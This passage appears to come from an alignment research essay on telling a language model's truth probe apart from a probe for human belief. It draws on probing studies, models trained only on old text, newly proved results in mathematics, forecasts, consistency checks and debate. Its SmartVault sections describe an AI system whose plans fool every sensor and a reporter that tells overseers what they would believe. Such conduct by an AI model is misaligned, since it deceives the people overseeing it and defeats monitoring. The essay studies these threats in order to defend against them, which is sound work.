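To test whether the model separately encodes what an era accepted, they trained a second probe to tell era-believed from era-false statements. It was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine similarity of −0.003 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). The cosine similarity of two random directions would typically be about 0.023 away from 0.

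This is good evidence that the truth probe isn't simply a probe for what the era accepted, but weaker evidence that the second probe is a human-belief candidate. The second probe was trained on two sets of false statements, so its labels contained no information about truth, and there was little reason for a direction fitted to them to align with the truth direction. The probe may also partly detect invented events, because the instructions specified superseded theories and mainstream errors for the era-believed set but included invented historical events for the era-false set. Finally, its 95.2% accuracy on these two sets doesn't establish that its answer reverses when a statement is negated, as a truth-like feature's must.

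The experiment mainly tested whether the truth probe's scores change when a model plays one of these characters. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of era-believed statements by only 0.05. Open Character Training, a more thorough method that starts from a written account of the character's outlook, raised them by 0.124. The two methods differed much more in their effect on behaviour. When a user challenged an era-believed claim that the model had supposedly just made, the model with the lighter training stood by the claim 14% of the time, and the model with the more thorough training did so 62% of the time.

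Enough training in character therefore shifts the truth candidate somewhat towards the character's beliefs. The largest shift, 0.28, was on false statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. It appeared in a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, not on playing a historical figure, and that model had become harmful in other ways too.

In these tests the statement was part of the user's message, so the model wasn't asserting it, which von Klinski and colleagues note as a limitation. This may help explain why the truth probe looks steadier here than the simple-statement probe did on answers the models generated in character.

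### Stories in which the reader knows more

Readers can check a mistaken belief without outside sources when the believer is a character in a story who has missed something. Psychologists use such stories to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave them to Mistral-7B, a small language model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story. In the other she doesn't, so she would call the statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" true, although any reader can label it as false.

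Zhu and colleagues trained two probes on each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One probe predicted whether a statement was true in the story, and the other predicted whether the main character believed it. The truth probe was accurate on many heads. The belief probe was no better than chance on most heads, but it exceeded 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers. Some heads carried enough information to predict both truth and belief.

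At first the model used this information poorly. It answered 95% of questions about a character's belief correctly when the character had seen the change, but only 33% when the character had missed it. Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations along the direction for "the character believes it, but it is false". Accuracy rose to 66% when the character had missed the change and fell to 85% when the character had seen it, so the probes had found something that influences the model's answers.

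Later models answer such questions much better. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how these models keep a person's belief separate from reality. Their prompts contained sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by an unfinished sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup's actual colour. Changing the part of the activations that holds the colour altered answers about Anna and about reality almost equally. Another part, at the point where the model answers, selects which colour it gives.

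They showed this by copying the second part from a prompt about a different object of a different colour. The answer switched between Anna's colour and the true one every time, and the colour from the other prompt never appeared. In three families of models, the directions that select the belief are nearly perpendicular to those that select the reality. When the unfinished sentence was only "The cup is", the models gave the true colour at least three-quarters of the time.

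A model can thus represent a character's belief and the fact at the same time, and researchers can separate the two. A probe meant to find truth can instead track the opinion of a person the prompt describes, such as Alice in the experiment with film reviews. Researchers can use a story label to detect such a probe.

The belief probes in these studies may not track what they are meant to. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work on more models found that the signal for the all-knowing view is fairly stable, while the signal for other people's beliefs changes with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording shouldn't matter. The signal may also not be specific to belief. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found attention heads that track whether a representation, such as a person's belief or an outdated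 photograph, differs from the current state of the world. They leave open whether the model has additional machinery for beliefs. If a supposed human-belief probe only detects a mismatch, we learn little about a candidate for human belief by ruling it out.

Truth in a story is also not quite the truth a researcher cares about, since Noor and the pitcher don't exist. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) is somewhat reassuring. It tested probes across five kinds of truth, including fictional truth, and in most cases they carried over well from one kind to another. But they failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

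### What one label rules out

A correct label on any of these questions rules out the candidate for the group that is mistaken, and no other. The last column of this table shows a candidate that survives every time:

| Statement | Truth candidate | Candidate for the mistaken group | Candidate for informed people today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrots dramatically improve night vision | false | true (popular belief) | false |
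| The luminiferous aether transmits light waves | false | true (Victorian belief) | false |
| Noor's pitcher contains oat milk | false | true (Noor's belief) | false |

With five candidates at the start, the three labels would leave two, and a whole encyclopedia of corrected errors would leave the same two.

The main objection to using known mistakes is that a signal for what informed people say would give the same answers on them as a signal for truth. We know that a belief is mistaken because somebody has corrected it, usually in print. The correction is then in the model's training text, often in the same paragraph as the mistake. For example, people who write about ostriches burying their heads mostly do so to explain that they don't. In the stories, the correction is in the prompt. A signal for what informed people say would help a model predict all this text. The labellers are informed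 people themselves, so premise 1 holds for this candidate too. Models may or may not have such a signal, but known misconceptions can't rule it out. Ruling it out would take a question that informed people get wrong, such as one on which a proof overturns what most experts expected.

Choosing more obscure mistakes doesn't help much, because the model has to know the right answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that the labels in a probe's training data reflect human knowledge, while nobody knows exactly what a model has learned. We can check on a map that Bissau isn't in Congo, but a model may never have come across the city. A probe with only two possible outputs will still classify the statement as true or false. If that output is wrong, a correct label eliminates the truth candidate only because the model doesn't know the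 answer. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) also suggests that truth probes detect a model's own judgement, which can differ from the facts.

Von Klinski and colleagues guarded against this by asking the model each question five times in its ordinary role as an assistant and discarding the questions it got wrong. This is sensible, but it strengthens the objection. The model readily gives the accepted answer to the remaining questions, which it can do by repeating what informed people have written, so these are also the questions on which truth and informed opinion are most likely to coincide.

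The labels are still worth having because mistaking a popular-belief probe for a truth probe would be bad, and a handful of well-chosen questions can reveal the mistake. Those questions can also reveal when a probe tracks the opinion of whoever appears in the prompt.

### Models trained only on old text

The objection depends on the correction being in the training text. A belief corrected last month avoids the objection for a short time, because the correction isn't in the training text of any earlier model. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans described how to get the same effect on a much larger scale by training a model only on text from before a chosen date.

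Several such models now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduced TypewriterLM, which has about half as many parameters and a training cutoff of 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others, including the Ranke-4B models, whose cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946.

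A labeller today is better informed than every author in talkie's intended training text, including the leading experts of 1930. A modern label could therefore rule out even the candidate that represents the informed opinion of the time, but only if the model has reached a conclusion that those experts missed.

Around 1930, most geologists in the English-speaking world rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, although he had published a good deal of evidence for it. Geologists came to accept it in the 1960s. If a truth probe on talkie scored continental drift as true, and a probe for informed opinion scored it as false, a modern geologist's label would favour the truth probe. Biologists around 1930 generally thought that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and better methods established the correct number, 46, only in 1956. A model trained only on the older text would most likely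 take 48 to be true. The truth probe and the informed-opinion probe would then both be wrong, and there would be no disagreement to label.

Most superseded beliefs are probably more like the chromosome example, at least for present models. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied models in which researchers had implanted false facts. Truth probes tended to score these facts as true, but they also gave them high scores in the original model, so part of this result may be probe error. If a truth probe tracks what the model takes to be true, it should score false claims as true when the training text is wrong. Present models are also still weak at working things out for themselves. After a few examples of computer code, talkie could write some correct programs, but only single lines or small changes to the examples.

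When such a model gives a modern answer, it may have learned that answer from a stray modern document. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text for anachronisms, yet the model has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM passed a broad check: it predicted descriptions of historical events less well when the events came after its cutoff, while a modern model showed little change over time. But an average over 2,344 events can't establish that a particular correction is absent. The chat version of talkie carries an extra risk because its later training used modern language models as judge and conversation partner, so the version without that training is better to probe.

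These models also may not represent the opinions of their period accurately. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the time believed. They add that telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 is no substitute, because it doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested how well models of both kinds represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930 and found none fully persuasive. This matters little for choosing between probes, because a probe that gives the wrong answer on a question where the model has the right one isn't the truth candidate, whether or not it describes the people of 1930 correctly. Historical accuracy matters only for saying whose beliefs the label has ruled out.

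Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie on web text, with the same architecture and the same amount of computation. For a controlled test, a researcher could train truth probes on both models using facts well known in 1930, then apply them to statements on which informed opinion has since changed. The researcher would look for a question on which talkie's truth probe gives the modern answer, its probe for informed opinion gives the 1930 answer, and no leaked document explains the difference. So far, Levine and colleagues have measured how surprising descriptions of historical events are to talkie, tested its programming and compared it with its twin on standard evaluations. Yakura and colleagues measured how playing a prediction game with talkie changed people's views of the past, but neither group probed the activations for truth.

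## Checking an answer indirectly

A researcher can either train a model on old text or wait for something to overturn expert opinion after an ordinary model's training has ended. Such reversals happened several times in mathematics and computer science in 2026.

Indirect verification means establishing an answer through a proof, a later outcome or a testable consequence. The labeller judges something easier than the question itself, such as whether one line of a proof follows from the lines before it. The researcher has to run both probes before the model sees the new evidence, because otherwise the human-belief probe may track what people think once they know the answer.

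### A counterexample that anyone can check

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. Where the determinant isn't zero, you can undo the map locally, meaning that different inputs close to that point give different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture goes back to a question the mathematician Keller asked in 1939. It states that if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first one everywhere.

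In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map that breaks this rule. With the abbreviations $u = 1 + xy$ and $w = u^2 z + (3u + 1)y^2$, it is

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} uw \\ y + 3xw \\ 2x - x^2(3y + xz) \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes some tedious calculus to confirm. The rest is arithmetic. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, $u$ is −1/2 and $w$ is 1/2, so the first coordinate is −1/4, and the other two are zero. No map can therefore recover the input from the output, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions and hence in all higher dimensions. The two-dimensional case remains open.

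The map was much harder to find than it is to check. Terence Tao estimates in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of a map like this could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which have to cancel. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map. Van den Essen later reached essentially the same map in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), using elementary algebra and making the simplest available choice at each step. But van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and found this route only after seeing the answer.

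A good student could therefore have labelled the conjecture reliably by late July 2026, though no mathematician could have done so in June. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 20 July 2026) also confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

The calculation leaves little room for error, but the wording of the question leaves more. A reader of *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post about the counterexample, complained that "Jacobian" in the post should have been "Jacobian determinant". "Jacobian" can also mean the whole table of the map's derivatives, so leaving out "determinant" can turn a false statement into a true one. If the table is constant and its determinant isn't zero, the map only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds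 fixed numbers, so one can always undo it.

### What the experts had believed

A label on the Jacobian conjecture rules out a candidate for expert opinion only if the experts had believed the conjecture, and many hadn't. Truong (2015), in *Some approaches toward the Jacobian conjecture*, wrote that its truth in higher dimensions was "not universally believed", and cited a 1997 conference where most participants had voted that it was false. *The Amazing Image Conjecture* (2010) called it difficult to generalise, "if true at all". People outside the field could easily have got a different impression. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains a conjecture as an idea that mathematicians believe to be true but haven't proved. A probe for the public's impression might therefore give "true", and a label would rule it out. But a probe for specialist opinion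 might well give "false", as the truth probe does, and then the label wouldn't separate the two.

The exponential time hypothesis is a better case. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with $n$ variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all settings takes $2^n$ steps. A search can be faster if it sets the three variables of a clause together. The clause rules out one of their eight settings, so the search needs to follow only seven branches, and it takes about $7^{n/3} \approx 1.91^n$ steps. Researchers have since found faster algorithms. The hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, is that for some $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, so such progress has a limit.

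In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that beats every such limit. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives its running time, apart from a much smaller factor, as

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n \,/\, \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The fraction that multiplies $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed $c$. OpenAI also supplied a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, another proof-checking program. Anthropic published its own refutation, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler proofs.

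*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post by Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch, includes an expert opinion from before the refutation. Gasarch had written the original text about two years earlier and left it unpublished. In it, Gasarch called the hypothesis "widely believed" and thought it was true. Gasarch's only reason was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, and the rest was "just my opinion". Only Gasarch can vouch for the date, but people seldom invent evidence that they were wrong. Of four favourite assumptions, Gasarch counts one that turned out to be right.

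Opinion was less settled on a stronger version, which states that for puzzles with longer clauses one can hardly improve on $2^n$ at all. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow conceded that nobody could be completely confident in it, but he thought a disproof was unlikely in the near future. In *MIT Complexity Theorist*, an interview from before the refutation, the MIT complexity theorist Ryan Williams told Peterman that he had been trying to refute it since graduate school. Peterman called this a minority opinion. Williams added that Russell Impagliazzo, who had helped propose the stronger version, always stressed that it was deliberately called a "hypothesis" and not a "conjecture".

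| Statement | Expert opinion beforehand | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | divided | false |
| The exponential time hypothesis | mostly thought true | false |
| The strong exponential time hypothesis | more often thought true, with open doubts | false |
| Finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about $n^2$ steps | mostly thought true | false |
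| Finding all the shortest routes in a network takes about $n^3$ steps | mostly thought true | false |
| The unique games conjecture, on the difficulty of approximate solutions | divided | true |

The new algorithms for the fourth and fifth rows take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps. The improvements are tiny, but they make the old statements false.

### Whether the model knows better than the experts

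These labels help only if the truth candidate had the right answer when the experts had the wrong one. An ordinary model from before October 2026 learned from text in which the exponential time hypothesis was a standard assumption. In such a model, a truth probe will most likely score the sentence "3-SAT needs exponential time" as true, and so will a probe for expert opinion. The models that refuted the hypothesis had to work the answer out. Even if a model can find a proof, its activations may not represent the conclusion as soon as it has read the question.

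A researcher could instead read the activations late in the model's reasoning, when it has found the algorithm but no person has seen it. The truth candidate should then give "false", and a candidate for the opinion of experts in general should still give "true". A proof checker could supply the label within days. But the reasoning is part of the text the model is processing, so a candidate for what a reader of this reasoning would conclude might also give "false", and the label wouldn't count against that candidate.

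### How far to trust a proof

Experts often take long proofs on trust. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he assumes a new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, but he has given up on fully understanding some of the field's most famous theorems and relies on their authors and other readers. A proof checker removes much of this dependence. According to the web page of Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the text is mainly AI-generated and people understand "some parts" of it. A true/false label for the result is still trustworthy because a formal version of the proof exists in Lean.

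*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to check that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, but no program can do it for them because the question starts out in ordinary language.

A label on one question can also settle others, but only in one direction. The strong hypothesis implies the ordinary one, so refuting the ordinary one refutes both. The ordinary hypothesis also implies dozens of results about other problems, including that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network takes exponential time. Refuting the hypothesis removes the argument for these results, but Fortnow warns that they may still be true, so a researcher who marked them all as false could mislabel some.

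Few answers can be checked with a proof. According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October solved 372 major open problems, under 10% of those the system had tried. Almost no questions outside mathematics have a formal statement to prove.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Labellers can settle many questions by waiting to see what happens, even when they can't settle them by judgement. Suppose a truth probe gives a probability of 0.8 that a river will flood on Friday and a human-belief probe gives 0.3. If the labeller sees that the river has flooded, the odds move by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of the truth probe. If it hasn't, they move by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5 to 1, in favour of the human-belief probe.

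One outcome is weak evidence, since a good forecaster who gives 0.8 expects to be on the wrong side one time in five. But the likelihood ratios from separate floods multiply. If the truth probe gives 0.8 each time, the human-belief probe gives 0.3, and the events really happen 80% of the time, the researcher needs about six resolved forecasts on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the truth probe. If the probes give 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the researcher needs about 150.

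Future events are also a slightly odd test of a truth probe, because the model can't contain the fact that the river floods on Friday, only information that bears on it. Questions with a fixed but hidden answer are a better fit, such as the result of a medical trial that has ended but whose data nobody has opened yet. A model might infer the result from the published chemistry and earlier trials while most doctors expect the opposite. The researcher can record both probes' answers and check them against the result once it is published.

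The wait may be long, or may never end. Fortnow's 2016 remark about the strong exponential time hypothesis wasn't tested for more than ten years, and it's still unclear whether the remark was wrong, because "in the near future" has no agreed length. Forecasts need a date and an exact condition to yield labels. In *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow discussed Williams's estimate of a 20% chance that P = NP and called it nearly 20 percentage points too high. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The question is still open, so both may wait a long time to find out who was closer.

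The researcher has to keep the exact model whose probes produced the forecasts until those forecasts resolve. If that takes a year, the result helps to choose between two probes on a year-old model. If the developer has since replaced that model, the choice carries over to the new one only if the same kind of probe works on both. Forecasts that resolve quickly avoid this problem, but they cover events such as prices and sports results, on which people also get quick feedback and so may rarely be confidently wrong.

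### Testable consequences

A claim that nobody can check may make some visible sign more likely. Suppose a sign appears 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds for the claim by

$$\frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{false})} = \frac{0.9}{0.3} = 3$$

Suppose a sign appears 90% of the time when a claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3, and not seeing it multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. The sign's absence is stronger evidence than its presence because the sign is rarely absent when the claim is true. Three independent sightings multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two sightings and one failure, also independent, multiply them by only 9/7, which is almost no evidence.

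Odds of 27 to 1 for the claim don't amount to 27 to 1 for the probe that endorsed it. The truth candidate can be wrong as well. If it is right on 90% of the disagreements, and the two probes were equally likely to be the truth candidate at first, the odds in favour of the probe that endorsed the claim are

$$\frac{0.9 \times 27 + 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 27 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 6.8$$

Even if the researcher were certain about the claim, the odds would be only 9 to 1. To get better odds, they need signs for several different claims, so that the truth candidate's occasional mistakes average out.

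In the SmartVault, the signs could be a scale reading from under the pedestal, the view from a second camera behind the first, or the path of a laser beam that the diamond normally bends. Christiano and colleagues consider having many cameras watch each other, so that nobody can easily tamper with all of them. They think this is worth doing but don't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated system may find plans that defeat every sensor.

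Suppose that in half of the cases in which the diamond is gone, such a plan fakes all three signs together, and in the other half each sign appears independently 30% of the time. All three signs then appear in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3³ ≈ 51% of the cases without a diamond and in 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the cases with one, so the evidence falls from 27:1 to about 1.4:1. Adding more signs of the same kind doesn't help, since the plan fakes those too. A sign that the system's search didn't take into account would help, but a researcher can seldom be sure of having one.

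Other questions have no signs that people could use to check the answer. Nobody could have discovered by experiment that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The fraction that multiplies $n$ in OpenAI's bound, ignoring the unknown constant, is still about 0.97 for a puzzle with a million variables. It falls to 0.13 only for $2^{10{,}000}$ variables, and no computer could store a puzzle that large.

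### Consistency across answers

Several answers may be inconsistent or improbable together even if nobody can check any one of them. Burns's method already uses the simplest test of this kind, which compares the answers for a statement and its negation, and human beliefs pass it easily. Tests on several connected questions are harder to pass. Christiano and colleagues' report gives an example, called "strange correlations", in which tampering and safety are negatively correlated in the human simulator's answers about the SmartVault.

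In an example with made-up numbers, the system proposes a plan too complicated for a person to follow, and the predictor is 99.9% sure that the video will show the diamond in place. A person who knows the plan and the video thinks it 60% likely that the diamond is safe and 40% likely that the plan tampers with the camera. The human simulator gives the same two probabilities.

If the diamond is gone and nobody has touched the camera, the video shows an empty pedestal. If safety and tampering were independent, this would happen in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of possible futures, but the predictor gives it a probability of only 0.1%. The human simulator's answers are compatible with the prediction only if the tampering happens almost exactly in the futures where the protection fails. That would be a strange coincidence in a plan whose steps are all fixed in advance and don't react to a theft.

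The direct translator doesn't have this problem. It might answer that the plan covers the camera with a picture of the diamond in every future, and that the diamond is safe in 60% of them. Tampering then has a probability of 100% and the video always looks good, so there is no correlation to explain. The researcher has learned that only the other reporter's answers require a coincidence, without knowing whether the diamond is safe.

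Some plans do react to a theft, for example by switching to a recording when the diamond leaves the pedestal. The anticorrelation is then real, and a researcher who took it as a sign of a human simulator would reject the honest reporter. The check works only if somebody understands the plan well enough to know which events could influence each other, and nobody understands the plans that cause the most worry.

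A bad reporter can also pass the check by being more confident. It could answer that the diamond is 99.9% likely to be safe and that there is no tampering. A trusting person would conclude the same from the video, and the answer fits the prediction perfectly, with no coincidence. If developers train a reporter to avoid strange correlations, they reward this answer as much as the honest one. A human simulator could keep its method and adjust only its final answers until they fit together. The check is more informative about probes that nobody has selected or trained to pass it, because a human-belief signal that arose from predicting text was not optimized to hide its inconsistencies.

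The exponential time hypothesis illustrates the limits of checking for consistency. Williams remarked that believing the strong version gives a "convenient worldview", in which many textbook algorithms are the best possible. Experts who accepted it and its consequences had a large, orderly set of beliefs with no known contradiction. A probe that tracked those beliefs would have passed any consistency check that people could write down in 2025, but it would have been wrong on the central question.

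Consistency is some evidence of accuracy. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues published tests of whether language models' forecasts obey the rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Forecasters that did better on these tests also tended to be more accurate. This helps compare forecasters before any outcome is known, but the correlation is across whole forecasters and can't provide the answer to a particular question.

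### Debate and help from AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent. The judge only has to decide a narrower dispute, such as whether a quotation supports the claim, rather than answer the original question.

Experiments suggest that indirect checking can help. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the human judges hadn't read. The judges picked the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. But this result may not carry over to the disagreements between probes, because these judges mostly lacked information, while the labels that would favour the wrong probe come from people who are confidently mistaken.

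In the example of the 1,000 questions, suppose debates let the labellers correctly answer the 200 questions on which they had no view, but change none of their 100 confident mistakes. Their accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, a large success by ordinary standards. But on the 200 disagreements, 100 labels now match the truth candidate and 100 match the human-belief candidate, so the two are tied. A study of debate would have to report separately on the questions that judges had confidently got wrong before the debate, because an average over all questions doesn't show whether researchers can use the labels to pick the right probe.

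A deeper objection is that an argument may contain a flaw that neither the judge nor the opponent can find. If an argument has 100 independent steps and the judge thinks each is 99% likely to be sound, the whole argument has only a $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ chance of being sound, but the judge can't point to a bad step. An honest opponent who knows that the conclusion is false can reply only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart.

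Williams told Peterman that he had been in this position with a correct proof. It showed that any computation of $T$ steps can run in roughly $\sqrt{T}$ units of memory, when most experts had expected almost no saving to be possible. For a long time Williams assumed that the proof contained a mistake. He rewrote it repeatedly without finding one, then asked two colleagues to look. One didn't read past the abstract, and the other couldn't quite follow the argument but began to believe it after reading a footnote. These were specialists with time to spare and nobody trying to mislead them, and they still found it hard to learn much from not finding a flaw.

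Formal proof avoids the difficulty because a computer can check all 100 steps. But it works only for questions that have a formal statement, and "Has somebody tampered with this camera?" doesn't have one.

AI systems can also help more informally. Tao used a chatbot to confirm several of the calculations about the Jacobian counterexample, and Fortnow recommends asking an AI when stuck on a proof. Such help may eventually make labellers much better informed, but it can also reinforce mistakes. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* describes asking Claude, a few days after the counterexample appeared, what mathematicians had believed about the conjecture beforehand. Claude replied that no counterexample existed and that the problem was still open. A labeller who relied on that reply would have made the same mistake as someone who hadn't heard the news. If the assistant and the labeller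 both depend on the same outdated text, their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right.

### Questions that get labels and questions that matter

Labels from proofs and outcomes aren't a random sample of all disagreements. Fortnow noted in 2018 that a single algorithm can show that a problem is easier than people thought, whereas showing that it is hard means ruling out infinitely many algorithms. Similarly, Williams observed that surprising algorithms turn up often, but when somebody proves that a problem is hard, experts had nearly always expected it. The available labels therefore come mostly from cases where experts thought something was impossible and somebody then did it. A probe biased towards "it can be done" would do well on these questions without tracking truth.

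Choosing only questions on which experts were wrong has a similar side effect. A human-belief probe with its scale reversed answers all of them correctly and also passes the negation test. A researcher should always include a few easy questions with known answers. These are enough to rule out the reversed probe, because it also classifies "cats are mammals" as false.

The difference in subject matter is harder to correct. A question about 3-SAT has an exact meaning, and its answer doesn't depend on what anybody wants people to believe. In the SmartVault, the system has searched for plans whose videos people rate highly, so the evidence people see may look good because it is misleading. A model could also represent mathematical truth and events in a room in largely unrelated ways. The probe that is more accurate on conjectures could then still track human belief, rather than the truth, on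 whether a sensor works.

Researchers can get closer to the real case by tampering with some cameras themselves, keeping a record, and running the probes on the resulting videos, as with the operator who tries to fool a colleague. The record gives every question a reliable label, and the questions are about camera tampering, as in the real case. But people thought of these tricks and managed to carry them out, so a probe for what an expert on camera tampering would conclude might also give the right answer for most of them. Christiano and colleagues worry about tricks that no person would have thought of, and nobody has a record of those.

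## When the model predicts human beliefs imperfectly

Proofs, later outcomes and staged camera tricks all give the labeller knowledge that the people tracked by the human-belief candidate don't have. If premise 2 is false, the researcher may not need this extra knowledge, because a candidate that mispredicts people's beliefs can be wrong even on questions people find easy.

Suppose the labellers are asked whether spiders are insects, and they all know that the answer is "no". The model learned from many texts whose writers call spiders insects, so its human-belief candidate might wrongly predict that these labellers would say "yes". If the truth candidate gives "no", the labellers' correct answer favours it, but one such case is weak evidence. Premise 4 can fail too, so the truth candidate will be the one that is wrong on some other easy questions. The researcher therefore has to compare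 how often each candidate is wrong.

### Counting errors on easy questions

Suppose people correctly label 1,000 easy yes-no questions. The truth candidate is wrong on 4% of them and the human-belief candidate on 6%, and the errors are independent. The candidates disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong:

$$1000 \times 0.96 \times 0.06 \approx 58 \qquad\qquad 1000 \times 0.04 \times 0.94 \approx 38$$

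The truth candidate wins about 58 disagreements and loses about 38, out of about 95 (57.6 + 37.6 before rounding). Its expected lead is 20, with a standard deviation of just under 10. Two equally accurate probes would differ by two standard deviations or more about one time in twenty, so a lead of this size is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

In general, if the truth candidate has error rate $a$ and the human-belief candidate has error rate $b$, then over $n$ questions the expected lead and its standard deviation are

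$$n(b-a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{n\left(a+b-2ab-(b-a)^2\right)}$$

Four times as many questions therefore give four times the lead but only twice the standard deviation.

The errors probably aren't independent, because both probes read the same model and both are unreliable on subjects it has no information about. This helps, because shared errors don't add noise to the score. If the human-belief candidate is also wrong on 30 of the truth candidate's 40 errors, the score is 30 to 10. The lead is still 20, but it is now more than three standard deviations.

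### What a few wrong labels do

So far we have assumed perfect labels. Suppose instead that 2% of the labels are human mistakes, and that the human-belief candidate matches 94% of these mistaken labels, the same rate at which it predicts other verdicts. The truth candidate is still right on 96% of questions, so it contradicts almost every mistaken label.

| Labels | Questions | Disagreements where the label favours the truth candidate | Disagreements where it favours the human-belief candidate |
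|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 980 | 56.4 | 36.8 |
| Mistaken | 20 | 0.05 | 18.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 56.5 | 54.9 |

The score is now about 56 to 55, which is too close to count as evidence, even though 98% of the labels are right. Labelling mistakes have this large an effect only when the model can predict them. If the labellers had instead mislabelled a random 2% of the questions, the score would have been 57 to 38, almost the same as with perfect labels.

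The share of predictable mistakes at which the lead disappears is

$$m^* = \frac{b-a}{1-2a} = \frac{0.02}{0.92} \approx 2.2\%$$

Above that share the human-belief candidate leads.

### Remedies for wrong labels

Christiano and colleagues discuss wrong labels in an appendix on data errors. Their setting is stricter because they want to train a reporter that may be extremely capable. If a human simulator predicts every verdict and a direct translator knows every fact, then $a$, $b$ and $m^*$ are all zero, and any systematic error in the labels favours the human simulator. As an illustration, they consider collecting a billion labels without a mistake. The 2.2% in the example is above zero only because the human-belief candidate predicts human verdicts less accurately than the truth candidate predicts the facts.

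They still regard wrong labels as a lesser problem. Training could produce a human simulator even from perfect labels, so developers need something else that favours the honest reporter. Whatever that is will also outweigh some wrong labels, though nobody can say how many without knowing what it is.

One of several proposed ways to reduce the damage is to stop penalising a reporter whenever its answer differs from a person's. Instead, the developers would generate an alternative to each answer and penalise the original only if a person finds it unambiguously worse. Arbitrary differences in how people answer would then no longer favour the human simulator. This doesn't work well for probabilities judged one at a time. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance isn't unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%. The method also can't remove a mistake that the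 person is sure is correct.

To deal with confident mistakes, Christiano and colleagues propose training an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong. The person may often become unsure and give no label, which is fine as long as enough confident labels remain.

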